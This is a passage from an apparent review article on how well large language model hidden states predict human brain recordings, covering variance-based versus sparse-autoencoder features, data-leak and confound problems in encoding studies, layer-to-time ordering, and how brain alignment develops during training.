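The texts matter for a similar reason. Lepori and colleagues' main dataset contains 200 unrelated sentences, chosen for variety, so they differ widely in topic and style. In a half-hour podcast, topic and style change slowly, and most of the variation is between neighbouring words. PCA finds the main directions for whichever text it is given, so its components carried over poorly between datasets. By contrast, the order of the SAE's features was fixed before Lepori and colleagues ran their 200 sentences through it.

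### Low-dimensional relations among 100 sets of features

Lepori and colleagues present their result as consistent with *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Vo and colleagues, 2021). That study found a low-dimensional structure connected to brain responses, but of a different kind.

Antonello and colleagues compared 100 sets of features, including word vectors, the layers of several language and translation models, and the outputs of programs that label parts of speech. For each set, they trained a small linear network to compress ordinary word vectors into the 20 numbers most useful for predicting that set. They then tested how well those 20 numbers predicted each of the other sets. If the numbers for two sets predicted the same other sets well and the same ones poorly, the two sets probably contain similar information.

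The main axis of this comparison explained 22% of the variance, and the second explained 10%. The main axis runs from plain word vectors, through the middle layers of LLMs, toward the vector of the next word. In five people listening to stories, feature sets near the start of this axis predicted activity relatively well in the auditory cortex, while sets further along did better in areas that many researchers associate with complex meaning, such as the angular gyrus. The researchers could also use a set's place in the whole comparison to predict where in the brain it would perform well.

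These axes describe how whole sets of features relate to one another, not directions within a hidden state. The study therefore doesn't show whether an LLM's highest-variance directions predict brain activity, and its findings are compatible with both Lepori and colleagues' result and Paris and Finn's.

### Whether a few huge numbers dominate the variance

The leading principal components could also be poor predictors because they mostly reflect a few enormous activation values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that LLMs produce a handful of such values. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. In GPT-2, these values occur only on the first token of a text and barely depend on what the text says.

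Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. If M is the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

share of the dominant direction ≥ M / (M + R)

The researchers apply this to hidden states without subtracting their average, but that makes little difference in a long text. If the first hidden state is 100 times as long as the others in a text of 8,000 tokens, M is 10,000 and R is about 8,000, so the first token accounts for at least 56% of the total. To test the cause, the researchers blocked the step in LLaMA3 8B that makes the first token's hidden state so large, and the hidden states no longer collapsed onto one direction.

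This could easily ruin the first principal component in Paris and Finn's analysis, but it can't explain why PCA needs hundreds of components, because one token can create only one direction. Using many stories, each with its own first token, would hardly increase the number of directions, because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the first token's hidden state becomes nearly the same whatever the text. For the GPT-style models, Paris and Finn also processed the transcripts in long overlapping windows and kept only the new tokens from each later window, so each transcript contributes just one first token.

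Some units vary unusually widely across all tokens, not just the first. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five of these "rogue dimensions" dominate standard measures of similarity between hidden states in GPT-2, RoBERTa and two other models. They tend to track punctuation and a word's position in the text. These dimensions could also take up the first few principal components, but no more. GloVe has no comparable units, so if PCA also needs far more directions than RRR with GloVe vectors, huge values are not the main cause of the gap.

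In Lepori and colleagues' analysis, very large activations on the first token could have the opposite effect. Averaging them over a sentence would produce a measure of token count, as it did for the two SAE features that activate only on the first token. Because these activations are so large, differences in token count could outweigh the ordinary variation between sentences. The direction with the most variance would then track token count, which helps predict activity in the language network.

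We don't know whether this happened. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large hidden states at the first token in Gemma 7B, a related model, but did not test gemma-2-2b. If it did happen, it would help explain why those two features are among the SAE's first 128, since a squared-error target gives great weight to very large hidden states.

These huge values also show that variance is a poor guide to what an LLM uses. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead did not change accuracy. The LLM depends on the values being large, but it uses almost no information from how they vary between texts. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions affect a model's predictions much less than their influence on similarity measures would suggest. Directions that predict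 brain activity may therefore be important to the LLM even if they have little variance, and a match with high-variance directions would not prove that the LLM relies on them.

### An analysis that could reconcile the results

The differences in selection, averaging and texts seem sufficient to explain the conflict, but no one has tested them together. Researchers could do so by running both analyses on gemma-2-2b, using the same layer and the same recordings. They would first find k brain-predictive directions, a₁ to aₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. They would then measure how much of these directions lies within the space spanned by the first 128 SAE features:

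overlap = (1/k) Σ ‖Paᵢ‖²

Here Pᵢ is the part of aᵢ inside that space. The overlap is 1 if all the directions lie inside it, and would average about 0.056 for 128 random directions out of 2,304. The same calculation would work for the first 128 principal components and for 128 later SAE features that are active equally often.

If the overlap is high for the general features and clearly lower for the principal components, both findings are right, and the SAE's order captures something about the brain that variance does not. If the overlap is just as high for the later features, the general ones probably predicted best in Lepori and colleagues' study because they are active more often.

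Researchers should also let LASSO choose among the first 128 principal components. If it predicted the brain as well from those as from the general SAE features, the conflict would come mainly from taking the components in order of variance. They should run each comparison word by word and with sentence averages, and with and without the first token, because either choice could change which directions have the most variance.

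## Confounds and test methods that inflate the match

Paris and Finn found that the directions in an LLM that best predict brain activity also carry information about a word's position in its sentence and how loudly the speaker said it. Such properties can make an LLM look more like the brain than it is, and so can a badly designed test. Both problems affected one of the best-known results in the field.

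### GPT2-XL and the noise ceiling

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five patients with implanted electrodes read 52 unconnected eight-word sentences. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to held-out text, divided by the noise ceiling. GPT2-XL scored close to 100% for the passages and the sentences, and 32% for the stories.

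The ceilings were low, at r = 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, so a perfect score on the passages meant explaining about 10% of the variance in the responses. Even so, earlier models had typically explained at most 30–50% of what was predictable.

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word predicted brain activity better (r = 0.44). They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. A GPT2-XL with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling. They thought the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, might therefore process language in a brain-like way even before training.

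The researchers checked for artifacts. For example, random word vectors with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL's hidden states scored below 15%, which showed that vector size alone was not enough for a high score. But their checks did not cover how they had split the recordings into training and test sets.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 45 models. Idan Blank co-authored the 2021 study and worked on both reanalyses.

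### How neighbouring scans leak information

In the passage experiment, each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a fixation mark for four seconds, with four more seconds between passages. Brain responses recorded close together tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as the slow blood response and drifting attention.

Suppose the words have no effect at all on some voxel, and its signal only drifts. The responses in this timeline are invented.

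| Passage | Sentence | Appears at | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 s | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 s | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 s | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 24 s | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 s | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 44 s | −0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 52 s | −0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 s | −0.6 |

A shuffled split assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random. Suppose the second sentence of each passage is in the test set. A regression given only the passage each sentence comes from will predict the average of the other three sentences' values, which is 0.73 for passage 1 and −0.63 for passage 2. The measured values are 0.8 and −0.7, so the predictions look very accurate.

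A contiguous split keeps each passage entirely in the training set or the test set. If passage 2 is the test set, the regression is fitted without data from it and makes the same prediction for all four of its sentences. This is the right result for a voxel whose activity doesn't depend on the text.

Neighbouring sentences in a passage have similar LLM hidden states because they share a topic and because researchers usually give the LLM the earlier sentences as context. A regression with 1,600 weights can therefore identify the passage a test sentence came from and predict the brain signal recorded during that passage.

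### A predictor that contains no words

To measure the leak, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that uses no information about language, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It gives every sentence its own feature, then blurs that feature over the neighbouring sentences in the passage. The second sentence of a passage might have the values (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) and the third (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with zeros for the features of every other passage. OASM must score zero with contiguous splits.

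With shuffled splits, OASM predicted the responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did. Hadidi and colleagues then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success it could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²both − R²simple) / R²LLM

Here R² is the fraction of variance that a regression explains in held-out data. If OASM explains 4%, GPT2-XL 5% and the two together 6%, GPT2-XL adds 2 points to OASM, so OASM accounts for 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of what GPT2-XL explains. The actual share was over 80% for the passages, over 50% for the electrode recordings and nearly 100% for the stories. It is probably lower for the electrode recordings because electrode signals change faster than the blood response.

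Some of OASM's success may come from language, since sentences in the same passage also have similar content. A shuffled split can't separate the effect of this similarity from that of drift, so its scores are hard to interpret.

With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero in all three datasets. In Feghhi and colleagues' slightly different analysis, however, it did no better than chance on the stories and explained about 3% of the variance for the passages. The original ceiling of 0.32 implies that about 10% was explainable, so GPT2-XL captured about a third of the explainable variance instead of all of it. This comparison is rough because the two studies averaged and scored the voxels differently.

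The leak also changed which models and layers looked best. For the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. The two layer rankings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86).

Hadidi and colleagues then retested the link between next-word prediction and brain match on 36 of the original models. With contiguous splits, the link was significant only if they included static word vectors such as GloVe, which do poorly on both measures. Among the models that use context, it was not significant in any of the three datasets. GPT-style models also no longer consistently matched brain data better than bidirectional models like BERT.

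Part of that lead came from the choice of hidden state. Schrimpf and colleagues had used the sentence's last token, which in these passages is always a full stop. Even with contiguous splits, GPT-style models significantly outperformed two-directional ones in 51% of comparisons when the researchers used the last token, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or summed across the sentence's tokens. A likely reason is that a two-directional model, unlike a GPT-style one, doesn't have to collect the sentence's information in its last token. The newer result fits Tuckute and colleagues' data, in which GPT2-XL and BERT-large did about equally well.

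### Position, length and single words

Contiguous splits stop the leak, but the LLM may still predict brain activity from very simple properties of the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a rival predictor from position and word rate. For the passages, it used only the sentence's length in words and its place in the passage. For the electrode data, it used the word's place in the sentence. For the stories, it used the time since the start and the number of words per scan.

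This predictor rivalled context-based models on the electrode data and outperformed them on the stories. It did less well on the passages, where Feghhi and colleagues added more complex predictors step by step. The table gives the variance explained by the best combination of predictors at each step in the two passage experiments.

| Predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
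| Adding static word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| Adding word senses and sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |

Adding GPT2-XL raises the explained variance by about a fifth in the first experiment and by about 6% in the second. But when Hadidi and colleagues added it to position, word rate and GloVe, predictions improved significantly in only about 3.4% of voxels. In the electrode data, where they compared it with position alone, predictions improved significantly in 4.7% of electrodes. For the stories, none of the 60 brain regions showed a significant improvement. They found similar results with three other LLMs.

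Hadidi and colleagues report that these simpler predictors account for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explains in each dataset. In Feghhi and colleagues' analysis of the passages, position and length accounted for 39% of GPT2-XL's explained variance in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Adding word vectors brought the totals to 81% and 90%. Word vectors represent what words mean, and a brain area that processes language should respond to meaning. Much of the match in the passages therefore seems to be real rather than an artifact, but it reflects which words a sentence contains more than how an LLM combines them.

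Position is ambiguous too. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A position predictor and an LLM will both capture that rise, so their overlap doesn't show whether the brain is tracking position or meaning.

### Why an untrained model scored well

Position and word rate explain the random-weight result more simply than a brain-like design does. They accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset, and adding the untrained model to them did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region.

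Feghhi and colleagues worked out how an untrained network can carry this information. One step in GPT-2's first layer turns numbers centred on zero into numbers with a positive average. If a unit averages 0.3 per token, summing its values over a sentence gives about 1.8 for six tokens and 3.6 for twelve, so the sum reflects the sentence's length. GPT-2 also adds a particular vector at each position in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random but the same for every passage, so the third sentences of different passages have somewhat similar representations.

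A linear regression can read both properties out of the hidden states, but the network uses neither, because it does nothing useful. This is perhaps the clearest case of a brain match that comes from information researchers can extract from a model but that the model has not learned to use.

### How far the criticism reaches

The 2025 preprint of the second reanalysis, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the theoretically interesting connections in the three datasets largely to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The more careful published version adds that many studies avoid these pitfalls, and its authors say they do not intend a blanket critique of the field. They found eight studies with shuffled splits, but only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had the problem.

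Samuel Nastase (2025), who studies brain responses to stories, had pressed for this kind of precision in *Open reviews*. He agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but worried that readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater". He pointed out that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that the link with next-word prediction has appeared elsewhere, including in a study with about 100 people in each of two types of recording. Hadidi and colleagues now describe the evidence from other datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

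Small datasets also put LLMs at a disadvantage. With a few hundred sentences, a regression can estimate five weights for position and length well, but it has to shrink GPT2-XL's 1,600 weights heavily and loses real signal. With hours of recordings per person, GPT2-XL might add considerably more to the simple predictors. Nastase raises another possible bias in the language localizer. It selects voxels with a uniformly strong response to sentences, and their responses may vary less with the meaning of the text than those of voxels elsewhere.

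*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) gives some independent support for a real match. The correlations between LLMs and fMRI responses persisted with fewer dimensions and with a different similarity measure, and they were specific to models trained on human language. This is evidence against the idea that any large network would produce them, but the match could still rest mostly on the meanings of single words.

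### A test that no language model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher bar, called L-PACT. An LLM has to pass four tests:

1. Its hidden states must predict brain responses better than simple features do, and better than the best of several scrambled or random substitutes.
2. Its pattern of scores across brain areas must resemble the way those areas relate to one another.
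3. Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must hurt the prediction of the matching brain responses in particular.
4. Its scores must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

A result also has to replicate across recordings, and a high score on one test can't make up for a failure on another. Jia applied these criteria to two sets of electrode recordings and one of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The models were small, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests, and Jia classes all of them as explained by the controls.

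Jia checked that L-PACT can detect a signal. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four tests. In one electrode dataset, a person's brain activity in one session also passed the second test when compared with another session. In the other dataset, the podcast recordings that Paris and Finn also used, one listener's brain activity failed the second test as a model of another's, so we can learn little from an LLM's failure on that test in this dataset.

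A bigger problem with the first test is that only 35 of its 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and measured responses to begin with, so there was little apparent match for the controls to explain away. Since Paris and Finn did use GPT-2 to predict responses to the podcast, Jia's analysis may simply have been weak.

Comparing an LLM with the best of several substitutes is also a very strict test. If an LLM and eight substitutes were equally good and differed only by chance, the LLM would come first one time in nine. Jia acknowledges that the controls can absorb genuine language-related signal. L-PACT is a useful list of what a strong claim would need, but its score of 0 out of 146 is much weaker evidence against LLMs than it appears.

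### Speech models and simple features

A study of speech models is more informative because its encoding models clearly worked. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used the same podcast recordings and contiguous splits. It compared hidden states from Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, which process sound instead of text, with six sets of interpretable features. These ranged from audio frequencies, through speech sounds and grammar, to GPT-4's answers to 56 yes/no questions about each word's meaning.

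The interpretable features accounted for over 95% of the variance that the speech models explained in the earliest layers, and over 75% in the last layers. Most of what these models share with the brain can therefore be described in familiar terms. As with the word vectors, this doesn't make the match spurious, since the features include grammar and meaning.

The researchers also tested meaning separately. In part of the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, the answers about meaning explained some variance that sound, speech sounds and grammar did not. The speech models captured about 40% of that variance. This share grew with model size and generally with the amount of preceding audio, and it persisted when the researchers controlled for surprisal and word frequency. A confound that depends only on the current sound would probably not grow with context.

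Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that shared variance does not show that a model computes the feature in question, or that the brain represents it in the same form. They suggest altering parts of the model and measuring how this affects its ability to predict brain activity.

### Which property did the driving

The main tests in the two closed-loop experiments avoid the leak because they used new scans as well as new text, and the slow drift in one session does not predict the drift in another.

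The designs also limit some simple confounds. Tuckute and colleagues' main test used unconnected six-word sentences in random order, so the drive and suppress sentences could not differ in word count or place in a passage. They could still differ in number of letters or tokens. In generative causal testing, a paragraph's place in the story could matter, because brain activity can shift over roughly the first 100 seconds of a story. Moving each topic to a different place in each story guards against this.

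New scans cannot separate the effects of properties that occur together in the selected texts. When researchers pick sentences with extreme predicted responses, they also pick up any properties that correlate with those predictions. Tuckute and colleagues' suppress sentences were mostly predictable and easy to picture, and their drive sentences were mostly surprising and hard to picture. The drive sentences would therefore produce a stronger response whether the language network was sensitive only to surprise or only to imageability.

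Researchers could separate the two by filling in the missing combinations:

| | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | "The children ran to the door." | "It depends on what you mean." |
| Surprising | "The octopus ironed my father's trousers." | "Tuesday's logic outlived its own permission." |

The drive and suppress sets mostly fill the bottom-right and top-left corners. Comparing the other two corners would help distinguish the explanations. If surprise explains the response, the octopus sentence should produce the stronger one, and if imageability explains it, "It depends on what you mean" should. Tuckute and colleagues' ratings suggest that both contribute, but the two usually varied together in the rated sentences. An LLM could help find hundreds of sentences for each corner, matched for length and number of tokens, and new scans could then measure each effect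 separately.

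## Where the match appears across layers and during training

Two studies with fast recordings found that an LLM's early layers match early brain activity and its deeper layers match later activity. Sentence length and word rate don't obviously explain this order, though they could help an LLM predict brain activity. The order could mean that an LLM and the brain go through similar stages when they process a word, which is a stronger claim than that they share some information about the text.

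### Deeper layers and later brain activity

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* analysed the same podcast recordings as Paris and Finn, from nine patients with electrodes. For each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, the researchers found when, relative to the start of a word, the layer best predicted activity in a given brain area. They then correlated these times with the layer numbers. The table gives the rank correlations for words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly.

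| Area | Electrodes | Correlation of layer with best time |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

In the temporal pole, layer 1 predicted activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The pattern also appeared with Llama 2, a later model from Meta. Hand-built descriptions of each word's sounds, parts, grammar and meaning predicted activity less well, and the times when they predicted it best didn't follow a clear order.

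A high correlation here means that the layers' best times follow a consistent order, even if the delays between them are short. Best times of 100, 101, 102 and 103 milliseconds in four layers would give a correlation of 1, and so would 100, 200, 300 and 400. The significance tests also treat the 48 layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so similar best times. Even a random drift from layer to layer can produce a large correlation. The more convincing evidence is that the order runs in the same direction in three areas, with two LLMs, and in recordings made by another method.

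In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) analysed MEG recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, from three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They predicted hidden states from brain activity rather than the reverse. They compressed each hidden state to 50 numbers with PCA and tested nine layers per model. Their "temporal score" is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best matches brain activity.

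Raugel and colleagues report 17 LLMs in the conference abstract and 22 in a longer version. The table shows how the temporal score depends on a model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on how much earlier text the model receives.

| Model | Temporal score |
|---|---|
| Average of nine LLMs | 0.99 |
| GPT2-XL, the lowest of the nine | 0.85 |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
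| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no earlier words | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |

The Pythia LLMs differ in size but share their training data and method, so comparing them is a fair test of the effect of size. Most of the benefit of context came from the first 50 words. Two models with a different design, which carry a running memory from word to word, showed the same order, but untrained models did not.

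### A shift from one word to the next

The order could have a simpler cause. In a left-to-right LLM, early layers mostly represent the latest word, while the last layers predict the next one. People hear the next word later, so deeper layers would match later brain activity even if the brain did nothing like the LLM's intermediate steps. The podcast has about 5,000 words in 30 minutes, so a new word begins roughly every 360 milliseconds. A shift of one word could account for much of the 500-millisecond spread in the temporal pole.

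This would also fit several of Raugel and colleagues' results. Very small models and models without context, which are bad at predicting the next word, showed no significant order. Neither did BERT and RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides, although they matched the brain about as well as the other models overall. But among models of different sizes, those that predicted words better did not have reliably higher temporal scores.

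The podcast study's researchers tested one version of this explanation by making artificial layers, mixing GPT2-XL's first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than these mixtures. This rules out a steady shift from one word to the next, but not an uneven one.

Two other results from *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* count against the simpler explanation. The order persisted for words that were not among GPT2-XL's top five predictions, for which the last layers would often have represented the wrong word. The order was also absent near the auditory cortex, where we would expect a shift between spoken words to be easy to see. The shift may contribute to the order but probably doesn't fully explain it.

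### No matching order across brain areas

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for an order across brain areas instead of over time. If an LLM's layers correspond to stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best predict areas that process sound, and deeper layers should best predict areas that handle complex meaning. Some earlier fMRI studies had reported this pattern.

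Researchers used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT model, testing on scanning runs they had left out of the fit. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity, and the map of best-predicting layers differed between languages. The hidden states changed steadily with depth, however, so the layers were not just copies of each other.

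In English, GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral 7B, a larger left-to-right model, showed clearer differences between layers in some regions, but no simple progression from sound to meaning.

Yang and colleagues also tested two possible reasons why some layers match the brain better than others. The first was prediction. They hid each word in turn, applied BERT's output step to each layer's hidden state, and calculated the surprisal of the hidden word. The second was intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the hidden states in a small neighbourhood. For each hidden state, it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other hidden states:

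intrinsic dimensionality ≈ 1 / average of ln(r₂ / r₁)

In a space with many dimensions, much of the volume around any point lies at almost the same distance from it, so the second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than the nearest. If r₂ is always 10% larger than r₁, the estimate is about 10, and if r₂ is always 2.7 times r₁, it is about 1. Unlike PCA, this measure can follow curves, so points on a circle have an intrinsic dimensionality of 1 even though PCA needs two components to describe them.

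Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimensionality followed the same pattern across layers as brain alignment, which was highest in the middle layers (although the paper describes its profile as U-shaped). Surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the last one, and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10.

This is fairly weak evidence against either explanation because there was little variation to explain. Even in the best-predicted brain network, the average correlation reached only 0.038 and differed little between layers. BERT's output step was also trained only on the last layer, so a high surprisal at an earlier layer could mean that the layer has the relevant information in a form the output step can't decode. Yang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that prediction or compression is absent from the brain or from LLMs.

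### Whether the layer studies disagree

The data are mostly compatible. Electrodes and MEG can easily detect a half-second difference, but fMRI is too slow. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the faster methods may detect effects that theirs misses. Their main model was also unlikely to show an order in time. It was a BERT model that received one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and Raugel and colleagues found no significant order with BERT even in MEG recordings.

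The electrode study doesn't clearly support an ordered match between layers and brain areas either. The middle layers matched brain activity especially well near the auditory cortex, where the early layers would match best under a simple hierarchy.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the match. Raugel and colleagues conclude that LLMs and the brain share a computational path, although in their conference abstract they use the more cautious phrase "partial convergence". Yang and colleagues think that much of the match comes from information about words that every layer keeps. In their data, static word vectors predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages. But when they directly compared BERT's input with its last layer in English, the last layer explained additional variance in 46 regions and the input in none, so context contributes something.

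Both views can be partly right, since most of the match may come from information that all the layers share and a smaller part from information that changes with depth. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* supports the existence of this smaller part, because early and late layers predicted some brain activity that the best layer did not.

The best layer for the inferior frontal gyrus was layer 22, the same layer of GPT2-XL that Tuckute and colleagues chose for the first closed-loop experiment. Two very different kinds of recording led to the same layer, which is reassuring. But if neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information, the success of layer 22 doesn't mean that the brain has a matching stage of processing.

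A closed-loop experiment could test the order in time more directly. Researchers could fit one encoding model to predict the early brain response from an early layer, and another to predict the later response from a deep layer. They would then find sentences on which the two models disagree and present them to people with electrodes. If the stages are real, the early layer should still predict the early response to these sentences, and the deep layer should still predict the later one.

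### Brain alignment levels off early in training

Researchers can find where the match appears in a trained LLM by comparing its layers with brain recordings. They can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see when the match appears and which abilities the LLM has gained by then. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 checkpoints of Pythia models in eight sizes, from training on about 300 billion tokens, with five sets of brain recordings.

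Brain alignment stayed at the level of an untrained model for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply. It peaked at around 8 billion tokens, about 3% of the way through training, and stayed roughly level after that. The curve looked much the same for small and large models.

The researchers compared this curve with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules, such as which of two sentences is grammatical. Functional competence is the use of language to reason or apply knowledge about the world. The models' formal competence also rose early and levelled off, but their functional competence kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes the formal side of language.

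Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*. They used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an LLM from the research institute Ai2, to predict the same *Little Prince* brain recordings, averaged over listeners. They tracked how much better the predictions became in the left half of the brain, where language processing is stronger, than in the right.

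This left-right difference appeared abruptly during training. At about the same time, the model began to assign a higher probability to "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and to write well-formed sentences. The change did not coincide with its progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, science questions or common-sense reasoning. The same pattern appeared with two Pythia models in English, and with OLMo-2 in French and Chinese.

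The difference between the two sides is useful because some confounds should largely cancel out. Word rate, for example, probably raises the scores on both sides. It may not raise them equally, so the comparison reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Brain alignment is still linked to grammar only by similar timing. LLMs learn many things early, including which words are common, which ones occur together and roughly what they mean. Any of these could produce a curve that rises early and then flattens. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that brain alignment rose before formal competence did. They suggest that grammar tests, which score each answer as right or wrong, may miss gradual progress. That is plausible, but alignment would also rise first if it depended on something simpler that LLMs learn before grammar.

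Averaging over brain areas may also hide later changes. Duan, Wang and Cai (2026) propose in a conference poster, *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network*, that different brain areas match an LLM at different stages of training.

Brain alignment improved along with next-word prediction only for about the first 2 billion training tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at prediction, but their brain alignment did not reliably improve. Their surprisal also predicted how long people take to read each word less accurately, probably because LLMs become better than people at guessing the next word. This may help explain why surprisal from a simple 5-gram model predicted brain responses as well as GPT2-XL's surprisal did in Tuckute and colleagues' experiment.

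### Models trained on stories or on code

Comparing checkpoints shows when the match appears, but it can't separate the effect of language from that of training in general. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* varied the training text instead. Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five on each of five kinds of text: simple children's stories, Python programs, functions written in C, and the same functions in assembly and in machine code, which are closer to what the processor runs. If brain alignment came from learning abstract structure of any kind, Python should have produced the highest scores among the code models and machine code the lowest.

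The table gives the correlation with brain responses, averaged over all 12 layers.

| Brain recordings | Untrained | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences, fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute and colleagues' 1,000 baseline sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences read word by word (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

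Models trained on stories gave clearly better predictions than models trained on code on the first two datasets, but the difference was not significant on the other two. The code models stayed close to the untrained ones throughout, and the expected ranking of the four kinds of code never appeared. This agrees with Parra's earlier finding that the match is specific to models trained on human language, although Parra carried out both studies.

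The difference between the story models and the untrained models is less certain than it appears in the table. With only three untrained models, it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On Tuckute and colleagues' sentences, the untrained models scored 0.274, which is 84% of the story models' score. Much of the accuracy on those sentences may therefore not depend on anything the LLM has learned.

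It is unclear what the stories taught the models. Parra replaced each content word in the training stories, such as a noun or verb, with its own invented word each time it appeared. Models trained on these altered stories predicted responses to ordinary English passages about as well as models trained on the originals (0.115 against 0.107). Shuffling the words within each training sentence did not significantly reduce the score either.

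These results fit poorly with the idea that grammar drives the match, because a model can't learn English word order from shuffled sentences. Each condition had only three models, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. Still, neither familiar word meanings nor normal word order seems essential for predicting these passages.

A model trained on stories might just be better at tracking where sentences end and how long they are. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and length predict responses to these passages fairly well, so adding both to the regression would test this explanation. Position and length can't explain the advantage on Tuckute and colleagues' sentences, which are all six words long and appeared in random order, but Parra did not test the altered stories on those sentences.

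Parra also moved parts of a story-trained model into models trained on code. Copying all 12 layers alone did not raise their scores to the story model's level. Copying the first four layers did, if the model also received the story model's token embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. The information that predicts the brain therefore depends on the layers and the embeddings together, so looking for it in a single layer could be misleading.

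Training for all these models stopped at about 500 million tokens. In the Pythia models, brain alignment was still rising at that point and peaked much later, so longer training could change the size of the gap. The study also provides little evidence about LLMs that learn from both text and code, as most do now.

### Whether stronger models should match better

Raugel and colleagues found that both the temporal score and the overall match improved from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Llama 3.3 70B was not much better than Llama 3.2 3B. Because the researchers reduced every hidden state to 50 numbers, the gains among the smaller models were not just an effect of having more units.

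Larger LLMs usually have more units per layer, which gives the regression more features and can raise brain-alignment scores in fMRI studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that model size did not reliably predict brain alignment once they controlled for the number of units. Earlier reports that bigger models match the brain better may therefore partly reflect the extra features.

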